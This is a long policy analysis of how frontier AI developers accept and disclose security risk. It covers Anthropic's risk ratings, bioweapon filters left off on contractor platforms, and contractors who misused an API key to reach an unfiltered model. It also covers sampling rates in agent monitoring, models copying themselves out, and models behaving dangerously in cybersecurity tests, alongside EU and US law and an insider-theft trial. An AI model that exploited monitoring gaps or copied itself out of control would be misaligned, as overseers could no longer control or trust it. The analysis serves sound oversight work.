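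In August, Anthropic did give some numbers for new kinds of weapons, according to thezvi. It estimated a 1 to 10 per cent chance that a given group would try to develop one, a 1 to 10 per cent chance that an attempt would succeed, and a 5 to 20 per cent chance per decade that someone would then release the weapon, deliberately or by accident. Multiplying the lowest figures and then the highest gives the chance for each group:

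0.01 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 1 in 200,000

0.10 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 1 in 500.

For ten such groups, the range would be about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade, which matches the overall range thezvi reported.

The February report cited an estimate that COVID-19 had cost the United States $16 trillion. If a new weapon did the same amount of damage, the expected loss at the lower end of the range would be

$16 trillion ÷ 20,000 ÷ 10 years = $80 million a year.

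At the upper end, it would be

$16 trillion ÷ 50 ÷ 10 years = $32 billion a year.

AI would account for only part of either figure, but the second would justify a budget hundreds of times as large as the first. The rating "low, with substantial uncertainty" could describe both. thezvi thought even the upper figure was too optimistic, because he expected large states to be much more willing to try.

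Rating risk in words has an advantage when nobody knows the probabilities, because an exact percentage would suggest knowledge the company doesn't have. Words can also show whether the estimated risk has risen or fallen, as when Anthropic raised the misalignment rating. A company could keep these benefits by defining each word as a range of probabilities. If "very low" meant less than 1 in 10,000 a year and "low" meant 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000, critics could argue about the evidence for a rating instead of what the word means.

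"Very low but not negligible" is especially hard to interpret. "Not negligible" suggests that someone should still work on the risk, but not how much work to do or what result would be enough. A register would make this clear by listing the owner, the expiry date and the event that would reopen the decision.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

Under version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, staff write two reports on individual models. The capabilities report covers what a model can do, and the safeguards report covers how the company will control it. The safeguards report lists the ways the model could lead to severe harm, matches each one to safeguards and security controls, and assesses the residual risk.

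OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of senior employees, reviews both documents. It can ask for more evidence, or it can recommend release, stronger safeguards, or a more limited release. The chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision, which explicitly includes accepting any residual risk. A board committee oversees these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

This comes close to the ISO rule, since it is clear who accepts the risk. But OpenAI's leaders also appoint the members of the advisory group, so a member who regularly recommends delay depends for their seat on the people who want to release. The board's power is a stronger check if directors hear about a problem in time. After the events of summer 2026, OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework, which may change the division of responsibilities.

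A process that begins with a model can also miss risks in other systems. OpenAI's shared code repository, which Reuters' sources criticised, is not a model and so has no capability threshold. A decision to leave it open to most engineers would not normally need a safeguards report. Companies need to record such risks in an ordinary security register, which outsiders rarely see.

At Google DeepMind, committees make the decision. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* defines "critical capability levels", which are similar to other developers' thresholds, and its tests are meant to raise an alert before a model reaches one. Under the February 2025 version, staff then draw up a response plan for a corporate governance body to approve. The framework lists three internal councils as examples, including one for the safety of highly capable AI. Before a general release, such a body must also find the safety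 case adequate, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the safeguards keep the risk acceptable. In September 2025, Google DeepMind extended these reviews to some large-scale internal uses of models that could speed up AI research.

Committees bring in more expertise and make it harder for one ambitious executive to push a decision through, but each member can assume the others have checked the details. ISO 27001 and the federal model both require a named person to answer for the accepted risk, and the framework doesn't name one.

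### Filters that were not running

One of Anthropic's main controls against people trying to make weapons is a set of classifiers, which are filters that check requests and answers and block dangerous ones. Anthropic listed them first among its safeguards in May 2025, and in February 2026 it cited them as part of its reason for rating the risk from known weapons very low.

For about eleven months, between May 2025 and April 2026, Anthropic's bioweapon filters did not run on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and judge their answers. The fullest press account is The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). Roughly 50,000 people used these platforms for about 133 million exchanges in that period, and most of these people could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, but many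 vendors' checks could not have stopped even someone who wanted a known weapon. Anthropic acknowledged that such a person could probably have got a job testing its models.

The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It turned off the blocking and stopped the system from recording conversations that the filters would have flagged, so nobody reviewed them. A lack of flagged conversations could mean that nobody had asked for anything dangerous, or that the system wasn't recording them. Anthropic could have told the difference by regularly sending each platform a harmless test message that the filters were supposed to block.

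The February report shows how the gap escaped notice. Anthropic counted the people it had checked itself and exempted from the filters: up to 10,000 at a life-sciences company, Claude Gov users with security clearances, and a few hundred others. The count was accurate for these approved exemptions, but it omitted the contractors because Anthropic had not considered their platforms a source of risk. The contractors were a much larger group, and nobody had approved their exemption.

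Anthropic had also thoroughly tested how well the filters resisted attack. It offered outside hackers up to $45,000 for a new way to get past the filters on a wide range of harmful questions, and more than 100 took part each month. They attacked a special version of the model with the filters on, so the tests could show that the filters were strong but not whether they were running everywhere.

Suppose that the filters block 99 per cent of dangerous requests and run on 99 per cent of traffic. The share that gets through is

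0.01 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.99 per cent,

about twice what the tests alone would suggest. Even this average is too reassuring, because a determined person would look for the 1 per cent of traffic without filters, where every request gets through.

A second check might have caught the problem sooner. In May 2025, Anthropic had also listed monitoring conversations after the fact as a safeguard. By February 2026, it had lowered the priority of this monitoring because the results hadn't been useful enough. It disclosed the change, as developers should in a risk register, but the rating didn't reflect how much more it now relied on the filters.

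### Correcting the rating

After finding the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search the contractors' side of the conversations for harmful biological content. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. Of the other 440, 378 came from exercises in which contractors deliberately tried to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, along with 30 randomly chosen transcripts from the exercises, and found no clearly concerning misuse.

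The Next Web reported Anthropic's view that the gap was very unlikely to have increased real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. That is reassuring about casual misuse. It is weaker evidence about someone patient, since the average contractor had

133 million ÷ 50,000 = 2,660 exchanges,

which is enough to spread a project over many short conversations. Anthropic itself has argued that serious misuse may only become visible across many requests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, this was one of its reasons for wanting to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days. If the search judged each transcript separately, it could have missed the same pattern.

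In August, Anthropic revised its February assessment of the risk from known weapons, raising it from "very low" to "low." The February rating had included the benefit of a control that was missing from part of the system, so the risk had been higher all along, even though the models had not become more dangerous since.

In a second failure on the same platforms, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used it for purposes outside their assigned work. An API key is a code that lets software use Anthropic's models. This route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of those weeks it gave access to Claude Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, without the biological filters. The contractors did not reach any model weights or customer data.

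Anthropic learned of this from an outside tip in April 2026 and cut off the access within 90 minutes. The response was fast, but detection was slow because Anthropic's own monitoring had not triggered an alert. Several weeks of unnoticed access could be long enough to lose a file of weights permanently.

Anthropic concluded that the missing filters pointed to an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". A rating can allow for this. If each of Anthropic's ten published weight controls had an independent 95 per cent chance of running everywhere it should, the chance that all ten did would be

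0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60 per cent.

There would be a 40 per cent chance of at least one gap. Gaps may also occur together, as they did when one setting disabled both blocking and record-keeping, and two controls that fail together provide little more protection than one.

Recording how much a control covers is more useful than simply listing it. Anthropic did this for the monitoring of its own AI agents in August. It checks all of the longer reasoning from the most common agent tools, but only 25 per cent of potentially consequential actions from common coding tools, and 0.2 per cent of most other traffic in which a model uses tools. At 0.2 per cent, the chance of sampling at least one step in a harmful series of 100 is

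1 − 0.998¹⁰⁰ ≈ 18 per cent.

Anyone approving this risk can see that the monitor would probably miss the whole series, which the word "monitoring" alone would have hidden.

### When the approver gains from the release

Anthropic disclosed the contractor failures itself, and thezvi credited it with revealing embarrassing facts that it could have withheld. But the two executives who approve its risk reports also want the company to succeed. GovAI said the reports are valuable for transparency but still rely largely on self-reporting.

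A chief executive's interests can diverge widely from those of outsiders, as an invented example shows. The chief executive owns 2 per cent of a company worth $500 billion, and releasing a model would add $10 billion to the company's value. The release also has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a catastrophe that destroys the company and does $20 trillion of damage to outsiders.

| | Gain from release | Expected loss |
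|---|---|---|
| Chief executive | $200 million | $10 million |
| Company | $10 billion | $500 million |
| Outsiders | Not counted | $20 billion |

The chief executive would profit from a release that might harm everyone else far more than it helps them. Executives also care about their reputations and about other people, and customers would benefit from the model. But someone with this much to gain may find it easier to believe that an uncertain risk is very low.

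There are good reasons to involve the chief executive anyway. Only someone with authority over budgets and release dates can stop a launch and pay for a better control. A safety officer without that authority could refuse to sign and be ignored. An approver who gained nothing from releases might also reject useful ones, because they would get the blame for an accident but no credit for the benefits.

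Anthropic's decisions in August 2026 provide some evidence on both sides. It raised the misalignment rating from very low to low after models had behaved dangerously in cybersecurity tests, although it thought its arguments probably still supported very low. The Next Web reported that senior people had argued for and against the change. The executives chose the less flattering rating, but this didn't oblige Anthropic to delay anything, because the policy ties its recommended protections to capability thresholds, not to these ratings.

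A developer can also change its thresholds. Until May 2026, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons applied to models that could "significantly help" the groups concerned. Anthropic changed this to models that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts, saying that the new wording better matched the real danger. In August, it wrote that its models might give such groups significant help but did not meet the new threshold. Under the earlier wording, it might have had to say that they met the threshold. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust.

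The two executives' wording matters most when they describe how dangerous the whole industry is. If they call the industry-wide risk high and rely heavily on the argument that Anthropic adds little to it, the board and the trust must approve the report, but if they call it low, their own approval is enough. The executives therefore have a large say in whether anyone else checks their judgement.

Anthropic also had its model Claude Mythos 5 review the August report, with access to internal messages, documents and code. The review took 24 minutes and began by disclosing a conflict of interest, since a Claude model was assessing a report on other Claude models. The review described the section on misalignment as candid and largely accurate, but called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports". It also criticized Anthropic for redacting an entire incident that could have been described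 in general terms. Anthropic called the criticisms fair and wrote that more detail would have been worthwhile with more time, but published the report without the extra detail.

Such a review can find omissions with little effort, and publishing it lets readers compare it with the executives' view. It can't replace an independent approver, because Anthropic trains the model, chooses what the model can read and decides what to do with its criticisms. The trust is more independent. Since April 2026 it has been able to request an external review of a risk report, but it did not request one for the report that disclosed the contractor failures.

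## What do laws and outside reviewers require?

AI developers still largely decide how well to protect their weights, but the European Union and three US states (California, New York and Illinois) have passed laws that affect the security of advanced models. None of these laws requires a particular RAND level. The EU's code of practice comes closest, because it names attackers that a developer must guard against and lists measures for doing so. The state laws mostly require a company to publish a policy and follow it, and the company decides how demanding that policy is.

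### Accepting risk under the EU code

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which roughly means the most capable models on the market. The Act presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers can meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice, but Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) explains that they may also show compliance in other ways. The institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part of the code on severe risks. The duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission's power to enforce them began a year later.

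A developer that signs the code has to write down how it decides whether a risk is acceptable. For most risks, it defines measurable tiers based on what a model can do, including at least one tier the model has not yet reached. It also has to explain why these tiers keep the risk acceptable, and add a safety margin. The margin must allow for models that improve after testing, tests that miss some abilities, and safeguards that someone gets around or turns off, as happened with Anthropic's bioweapon filters on its contractor platforms.

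The developer may then develop, sell or use the model only if it finds the risk acceptable. If it doesn't, it has to add safeguards and assess the risk again before going ahead, and it may have to restrict or withdraw the model. This rule is stricter than Anthropic's policy, which no longer promises a pause. But the developer sets the criteria for acceptable risk, so it could make them loose enough that it never has to stop. The main check is that it must justify the criteria to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models.

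### The attackers a signatory must name

The code also requires each developer to set a "Security Goal" that states which attackers its security should stop. These must include insiders and "non-state external threats". The code defines non-state external threats as attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, and who have major attack infrastructure but no existing access to the target. This definition matches RAND's OC3 category except for the currency.

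The EU code defines insiders broadly, including senior managers, researchers, industrial spies on the staff, and models that try to copy themselves out of the company. Anthropic's ASL-3 standard excludes employees who can access systems that process weights from the threats it covers. A signatory with that exclusion in its own standard would find it hard to reconcile with the code and would need a broader security goal for the EU.

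The code doesn't set a capability level at which developers must protect against states. But the goal has to cover "other expected threat actors", taking into account what the developer's models can do now and will probably be able to do, so a developer that expects a foreign intelligence service to attack should name it.

The code then lists measures for reaching the goal. Those most relevant to weights include:

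- a secure register of every device and location that stores them
- encryption in storage and in transit, with the keys in a dedicated security chip
- alerts when someone copies weights to a device the company doesn't manage
- a check at least every six months on which people and programs may access them
- limits on how fast data can leave through software that handles the weights
- background checks on anyone who can read or alter the weights, and periodic tests of employees' integrity
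- isolated environments that make it harder for a model to copy itself out

Some of the measures the code lists go beyond SL3. RAND introduces integrity tests at SL4, along with hardware that shields weights while a model is running. But the code calls for such hardware only "as appropriate", and a developer can replace most listed measures with others that achieve the same objective. The developer can also introduce measures in stages as its models become more capable. The code therefore sets a firmer minimum for which attackers a company must consider than for what it must do about them.

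Nearly all the AI-specific measures on the list protect weights. Few separately cover algorithmic insights, so a developer could follow the list and still let knowledge of a valuable training method spread through the whole company.

### The exemption for weaker models

The code applies marginal-risk reasoning by waiving its security duties for any model that is less capable than at least one model the public can download.

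The exemption applies only if the model is inferior to one that can be downloaded, so a model that equals a downloadable rival still needs protection. The duty to protect a model can also lapse as open-weight models improve. If they trail the best closed models by several months, a developer might have to guard a new model's weights for less than a year. The exemption is harder to apply when a model is worse than an open rival at most tasks but better at biology, because it refers only to capabilities in general. A cautious developer would compare the abilities that could cause severe harm.

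A single careless release can also remove the duty from many companies at once. If a developer published the weights of the world's most capable model, every other signatory could claim the exemption for its current models. The exemption would make sense for those models, because their theft would add little danger, but the companies might need the same defences again a few months later. Dropping them in the meantime would be unwise, because they take six to twelve months to build.

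### What the AI Office sees

Before putting a model on the market, the developer sends the AI Office a report justifying that decision. The report has to describe the Security Goal, all the measures in place, and how closely they match outside guidance such as RAND's study. It also has to give the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Developers update the report at least every six months for their most capable models, with some exceptions.

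The AI Office receives the report without the redactions made in public versions, unless national security law requires them. To judge the residual risk, a regulator would need information such as the caveats that Anthropic removed from its public list of weight controls. A developer must also include any available reports from outside security reviews, as far as confidentiality agreements allow. The code calls for such reviews if the company's own expertise is inadequate, but does not set how often they should occur.

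The AI Office needs skilled staff to assess these reports. When the Commission published the final code in 2025, the independent experts who had led the drafting of this part warned that the office needed many more specialists, and they supported a proposal to expand its AI safety unit to 100 staff. They also wrote that nobody at the office was assigned to follow developments at the frontier of AI. If the office can't tell a strong security argument from a weak one, a full report adds little to self-assessment. Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information or access to a model, and to order a recall.

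### Publish a policy and follow it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm ZwillGen. The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), places the main duties on developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk, which the law defines as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

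SB 53 requires the company's framework to describe how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorised changes or transfers by insiders and outsiders. The framework must also explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The law doesn't specify which attackers the company must stop. On a plain reading, a policy that guards only against amateurs could comply if the company describes it honestly and follows it.

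A developer that breaks its policy faces a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the state's Attorney General can sue. This makes voluntary promises enforceable, but it also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer that commits to SL3 by a fixed date risks a penalty if it is late, but it is hard to prove that a developer has broken a promise of "appropriate" protection. A company may also weaken its policy, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

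The penalty is small next to the cost of serious security. Suppose that a developer skips a $20 million control that its policy requires, and faces a 10 per cent chance of a $1 million penalty. The expected penalty is

0.10 × $1 million = $100,000.

Even if the penalty were certain, the company would save $19 million. Unless a court counts the failure as many separate violations, the main incentives to comply would be the embarrassment and legal costs of a violation, and executives' wish to keep their word.

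SB 53 keeps information about internal use more confidential. A large developer sends summaries of its internal risk assessments to California's Office of Emergency Services every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses. The public has no right to see these summaries. The state therefore learns about models that may never go on sale, such as Anthropic's Model 2, but it relies on the company's own summary.

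The state's rule for reporting incidents has a large gap. Theft of weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, so that category doesn't require a developer to report that a spy copied a model if nobody was hurt. The EU code requires developers to file an initial report within five days of learning of a serious breach that involves theft of weights. Early warning is more useful than a report after someone has used the weights, because nobody can recall them once they are copied.

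### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and amendments to it on 27 March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amendments align it with California's act, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so its provisions on weights and internal use probably require much the same disclosures. The bill's stated purpose, in New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, is to increase transparency, and the bill leaves collective safety partly to developers' own care.

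New York's law differs most in its enforcer, the Department of Financial Services, which can write detailed rules and so could require more than the act itself does. The governor and the legislature agreed on penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours, but the final law dropped an earlier plan for independent audits, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

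Illinois kept the audit requirement in SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) write that the law goes a significant step further than those of the other two states by requiring an annual independent audit. The engrossed bill that preceded the final act, Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, has provisions on weights and internal use that are almost identical to California's, and it makes both the published framework and the audits compulsory from 1 January 2028.

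Under the engrossed bill, the auditor can read unredacted documents and must assess the developer's internal controls. Neither company may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer can't make payment depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, who may want to be hired again the next year. The state receives a redacted copy, so the auditor may be the only outsider who sees everything.

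The auditor examines whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. An auditor could therefore find that a control is missing from some clusters, as Anthropic's filters were, but would not have to conclude that the policy itself is too weak. For example, if a company openly excludes employees with access from its security standard, the auditor can confirm the exclusion without objecting to it.

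| Law | Dates | Minimum protection | Who checks | Consequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, through the code | Duties from August 2025, enforcement from August 2026 | Must address insiders and OC3-type outsiders, with listed measures or equivalents | AI Office | Demands for information or access; recall of a model |
| California SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | No set level; publish a policy and follow it | Attorney General, with no compulsory audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
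| New York RAISE Act | In force from 1 January 2027 | No set level; safety plan and disclosures | Department of Financial Services | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |
| Illinois SB 315 (engrossed bill) | Policy and audits from 1 January 2028 | No set level; publish a policy and follow it | Yearly independent auditor and Attorney General | Up to $1 million, then $3 million for each further violation |

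Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the state laws apply to any major developer whose models people in those states can use, wherever the developer is based. It also cites a projection that the number of models above the 10²⁶ threshold will grow from a handful to about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

### Questions from Washington

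The US federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. According to Crowell & Moring, an executive order set up a voluntary framework for frontier models and lets the director of the National Security Agency decide how much computing power brings a model under it.

Members of Congress have written to AI companies to ask about their security. On 30 April 2026, the Office of Senator Banks (2026) announced nine letters to the heads of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Microsoft. The letters ask how the companies detect Chinese espionage and manage insider threats, whether they can prevent Chinese actors from stealing their models, and whether they would notify the government of a threat. Anthropic had already answered part of this in its February risk report, where it wrote that it had not achieved defence against the most capable states. Letters can put such admissions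 on record, but they don't oblige companies to improve their security.

In a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 13 August, Representative Ro Khanna asked why the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal body for AI testing and standards, had no permanent leader (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition with the Chinese Communist Party, also asked why the center had stopped publishing findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. His letter concerned the assessment of foreign models, not the protection of American ones, but a body without a permanent leader would also struggle to write and enforce a security standard.

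### How outsiders score the policies

The state laws enforce whatever a company writes in its policy, so much depends on how specific the policy is. Stelling, Murray and colleagues at SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI developers' risk management, scored the policies of 12 companies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (December 2025). They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

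Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere scored lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that copied the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent. Some company had already committed to each of those practices, so a developer can't easily call them impossible.

Stelling and colleagues count weight security among "containment measures", the controls that prevent theft and stop models from copying themselves out of a developer's systems. Containment is one of three parts of "risk treatment"; the others are safeguards against misuse and evidence that a model is safe. The median score for risk treatment was 21 per cent, and a company that copied the best practices of its peers could reach at most 54 per cent. These scores combine all three parts, so a company with good containment could still score poorly.

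The results on accepting risk were worse. Every company scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would tolerate, because policies used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without measurable conditions. Most companies also used phrases such as "may consider", which let them decide later what to do. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. The median score for having a dedicated risk executive was also zero, although Anthropic scored 75 per cent.

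A low score doesn't prove that a company's weights are easy to steal. Stelling and colleagues assessed whether a policy contains a commitment, not how good the control is or whether it works. They acknowledge that companies may do more or less than they write. Scoring also required some subjective judgement, and the benchmark came from earlier work by Siméon Campos, who helped write the evaluation. The evaluation became outdated quickly because Anthropic replaced its policy two months later.

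The AI Safety Index, from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk, assesses companies more broadly. Stelling and colleagues describe it as 33 indicators in six areas, including practices outside the published frameworks. A broad grade may help someone choose an employer or an investment, but it is less useful for judging how well a company protects its weights, because good results elsewhere can hide weak security. Neither kind of scoring includes an attempt to break into a company's systems.

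### Lessons from other industries

Regulators of other dangerous industries don't usually let companies set security standards entirely by themselves. For the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (2025), Mitch, Malone and colleagues examined seven US systems for enforcing security standards, including some in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, and interviewed experts from government, AI companies and cybersecurity. The bodies that created the seven systems believed that market forces alone would not produce adequate protection.

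Mitch and colleagues found that an effective system needs capable leadership, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or lost benefits for companies that don't comply. If one of these is weak, fewer companies comply and security gaps become more common. Of these, California has penalties but no common requirement for weights and no compulsory inspection. Illinois adds verification. The EU has requirements and a regulator, though the regulator's capacity is uncertain.

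The study compares four options for the United States. The ratings below are the researchers' judgements.

| Option | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory standards set by government | High | High | High |
| Approval required to sell to the federal government | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Certification run by the industry | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
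| Self-regulation with government help | Low | Low | None |

Only the first option would cover every high-risk developer and aim to stop attacks by states. It would involve inspections, government break-in tests, and the power to suspend a company's operations. The second resembles the federal authorisation of computer systems, with security levels that depend on how sensitive the work is. A developer could avoid it by giving up federal customers. Industry certification would draw on engineers who know what works, but companies might keep the standard low so that they could all pass.

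### Should a security level be compulsory?

A law that sets a compulsory level of security can require every developer to strengthen its protections at the same time. This would address two problems that a careful company can't solve alone. A theft can harm people outside the company, and a thief can target a rival with weaker security instead.

Mitch and colleagues also warn that overly strict requirements could slow innovation, keep small companies out of the market, and weaken the United States against foreign competitors. They recommend requirements in proportion to both the danger and the company's resources. These two aims conflict when a small company trains a very dangerous model. A company's small size doesn't make its weights less attractive to thieves, so easing requirements for small companies makes sense for paperwork but much less for the protection of weights.

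Lawmakers would also have to decide what to require. RAND did not intend its 2024 benchmarks as a compliance regime, and nobody can build SL5 yet. SL3 is a more realistic minimum because companies can reach it with existing technology. A law could specify which kinds of attackers companies must be able to stop, require outside testing, and let regulators update the list of controls. This would be close to the EU code but give companies less discretion through phrases like "as appropriate".

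### Checking what has to stay secret

In *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, Jason Ross Arnold (2025) doubts that disclosure can protect AI laboratories, because a published safety plan doesn't stop a spy. He argues that the most advanced laboratories resemble private nuclear facilities more than ordinary companies, and cites a report by the consultancy Gladstone AI that described attacks that could paralyse a data centre for less than $20,000.

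Arnold proposes rules that grow stricter with the danger of the model. Low-risk models would stay unregulated. Developers of intermediate-risk models would have to disclose their safety tests, but the state would enforce secrecy about weights and new methods. For the riskiest models, he wants government-audited data centres, security clearances for staff, and classification of the models and the methods behind them as state secrets. He presents the cost as a joint investment by government and companies, which would partly answer the objection about burden.

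Classification would stop thieves from learning about a company's defences, but it would also stop outside researchers from finding faults in them. Stelling and colleagues, for example, could not score a secret policy. Staff might also be less able to warn the public, and strict compartments would slow research for the same reasons that ISL5 is already so burdensome. Arnold, who has written about the harms of excessive government secrecy, accepts that transparency has value but considers it too weak against espionage.

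Existing laws balance disclosure against secrecy by letting inspectors read more than the public can. California lets a company redact details that would endanger its security, but the company must give a reason and keep the original for five years. The Illinois bill lets a developer require auditors to work on its premises and forbid them to copy documents. The EU accepts reports through a secure channel. Each additional reader makes it more likely that someone will notice a missing control, but also gives a thief another place to look for a description of the defences.

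## What have reviews and incidents shown about the risks that were accepted?

Outsiders can rarely read a developer's full security records, so most of what they know about the risks companies have accepted comes from incidents and from reviews that reached the press.

### Ratings at or just below SL3

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security reviews placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The newspaper attributed the rating to two unnamed people, and Reuters could not verify it. The reviews estimated how well the companies could resist an attack. As a Greek account of the story in newmoney points out, they did not find that anyone had stolen a model.

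Two former US officials commented under their own names in Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers*. Brianna Rosen, who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, said the companies "are not even fully at Rand SL-3". She thought this was well below what they needed against a state such as China, and that they would need classified threat assessments and specialist help from the government. Anne Neuberger pointed to a gap between the dangers the companies describe and the money they spend on security. Rosen is research director at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, which has called for more secure data centres, so she has a position in the debate. Readers can take that into account, which they can't do with the two unnamed sources.

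Anthropic replied that it had invested heavily in protecting its weights, especially in recent months, and that defending them against states required continued cooperation between companies and governments. OpenAI said that protecting its weights was among its highest priorities and that it used several layers of defence, including its most advanced AI. According to newmoney, neither company claimed to have reached SL3.

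Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, reports that Anthropic also disputed how the reviews had been described, because RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. Faisal writes for a small news site, and neither Gupta nor newmoney mentions this objection. If the objection is accurate, the rating could be wrong in either direction, because the reviewers would miss both secret controls and gaps such as the bioweapon filters that weren't running on Anthropic's contractor platforms.

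The reviews add little about defence against states, since Anthropic had already written in February that it had not achieved defence against the most capable ones. They do add that the companies may not fully meet SL3 either. Anthropic could fall short of SL3 even if it could stop every criminal gang, because its ASL-3 standard does not cover threats from employees who work with the weights. The companies may also have lacked time, since one that began installing RAND's detailed SL3 controls when they came out in August 2026 would probably not have finished by December.

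The risk from states may also have grown since the companies accepted it. Two days before the Financial Times story, the US National Security Agency warned that undisclosed discoveries by leading AI companies posed a "significant threat" to encryption. A joint statement with other US officials described the risk as not immediate or widespread, according to Daily Sabah. Even so, intelligence services already collect encrypted messages in the hope of reading them later, and a model that can help break encryption could be useful to them. Anthropic's 2024 argument that states would gain little from a stolen model is hard to apply to such a model.

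The December 2026 ratings can't show whether either company had become more secure, because earlier outside judgements don't provide a baseline. RAND's 2024 judgement on SL5 and Nevo's later one covered the whole industry and did not assign a level to any named company. In December 2025, SaferAI's researchers scored written policies, not defences.

### Two engineers

One insider case has gone through a full trial. Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019 and worked on the supercomputers that train its AI models. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that prosecutors alleged he uploaded confidential information to a personal Google Cloud account from 21 May 2022 to 2 May 2023. The Justice Department's announcement, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Superseding Indictment Charges Chinese National in Relation to Alleged Plan to Steal*, put the total at more than 1,000 files.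 The files described Google's AI chips and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The trade secrets listed did not include model weights.

Over those 346 days, 1,000 files would be about three a day. At the trial, prosecutors presented more than 2,000 pages. If each page held 3,000 bytes of plain text, the total would be

2,000 × 3,000 bytes = 6 megabytes.

Sending that would take one minute at the illustrative limit of 100 kilobytes a second used earlier. Diagrams would make the real files larger, but a limit designed to catch someone copying terabytes of weights would still do little to stop this kind of theft.

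Prosecutors also alleged that while Ding was in China promoting his own company, he had an intern use his identification card to make it look as if Ding was in the office. Card records are therefore weak evidence of where the card's owner is.

A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that a judge threw out part of the conviction on 20 August. The judge's reason, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, was that the evidence did not prove Ding knew or intended at the time that his actions would benefit the Chinese government. The trade-secret convictions stood, and on 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than 12 months in prison. Each trade-secret count carried a maximum of ten years, so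 the threat of prosecution may deter insiders less than the maximum sentence suggests. Ding is appealing, and the US State Department has imposed sanctions on his business network, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

A jury and a judge heard the same evidence about Ding's intentions and reached different conclusions. A security team watching a current employee has much less evidence, so it can't reliably adjust its defences to the employee's motives. This matters for standards that treat insiders working for a state differently from other insiders, as ASL-3 does.

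The trial was about Ding's guilt and did not settle whether anyone at Google had accepted the risk. Some of the risk was unavoidable, because engineers who work on a supercomputer need to read its designs. Uploads to personal accounts are easier to restrict without stopping that work.

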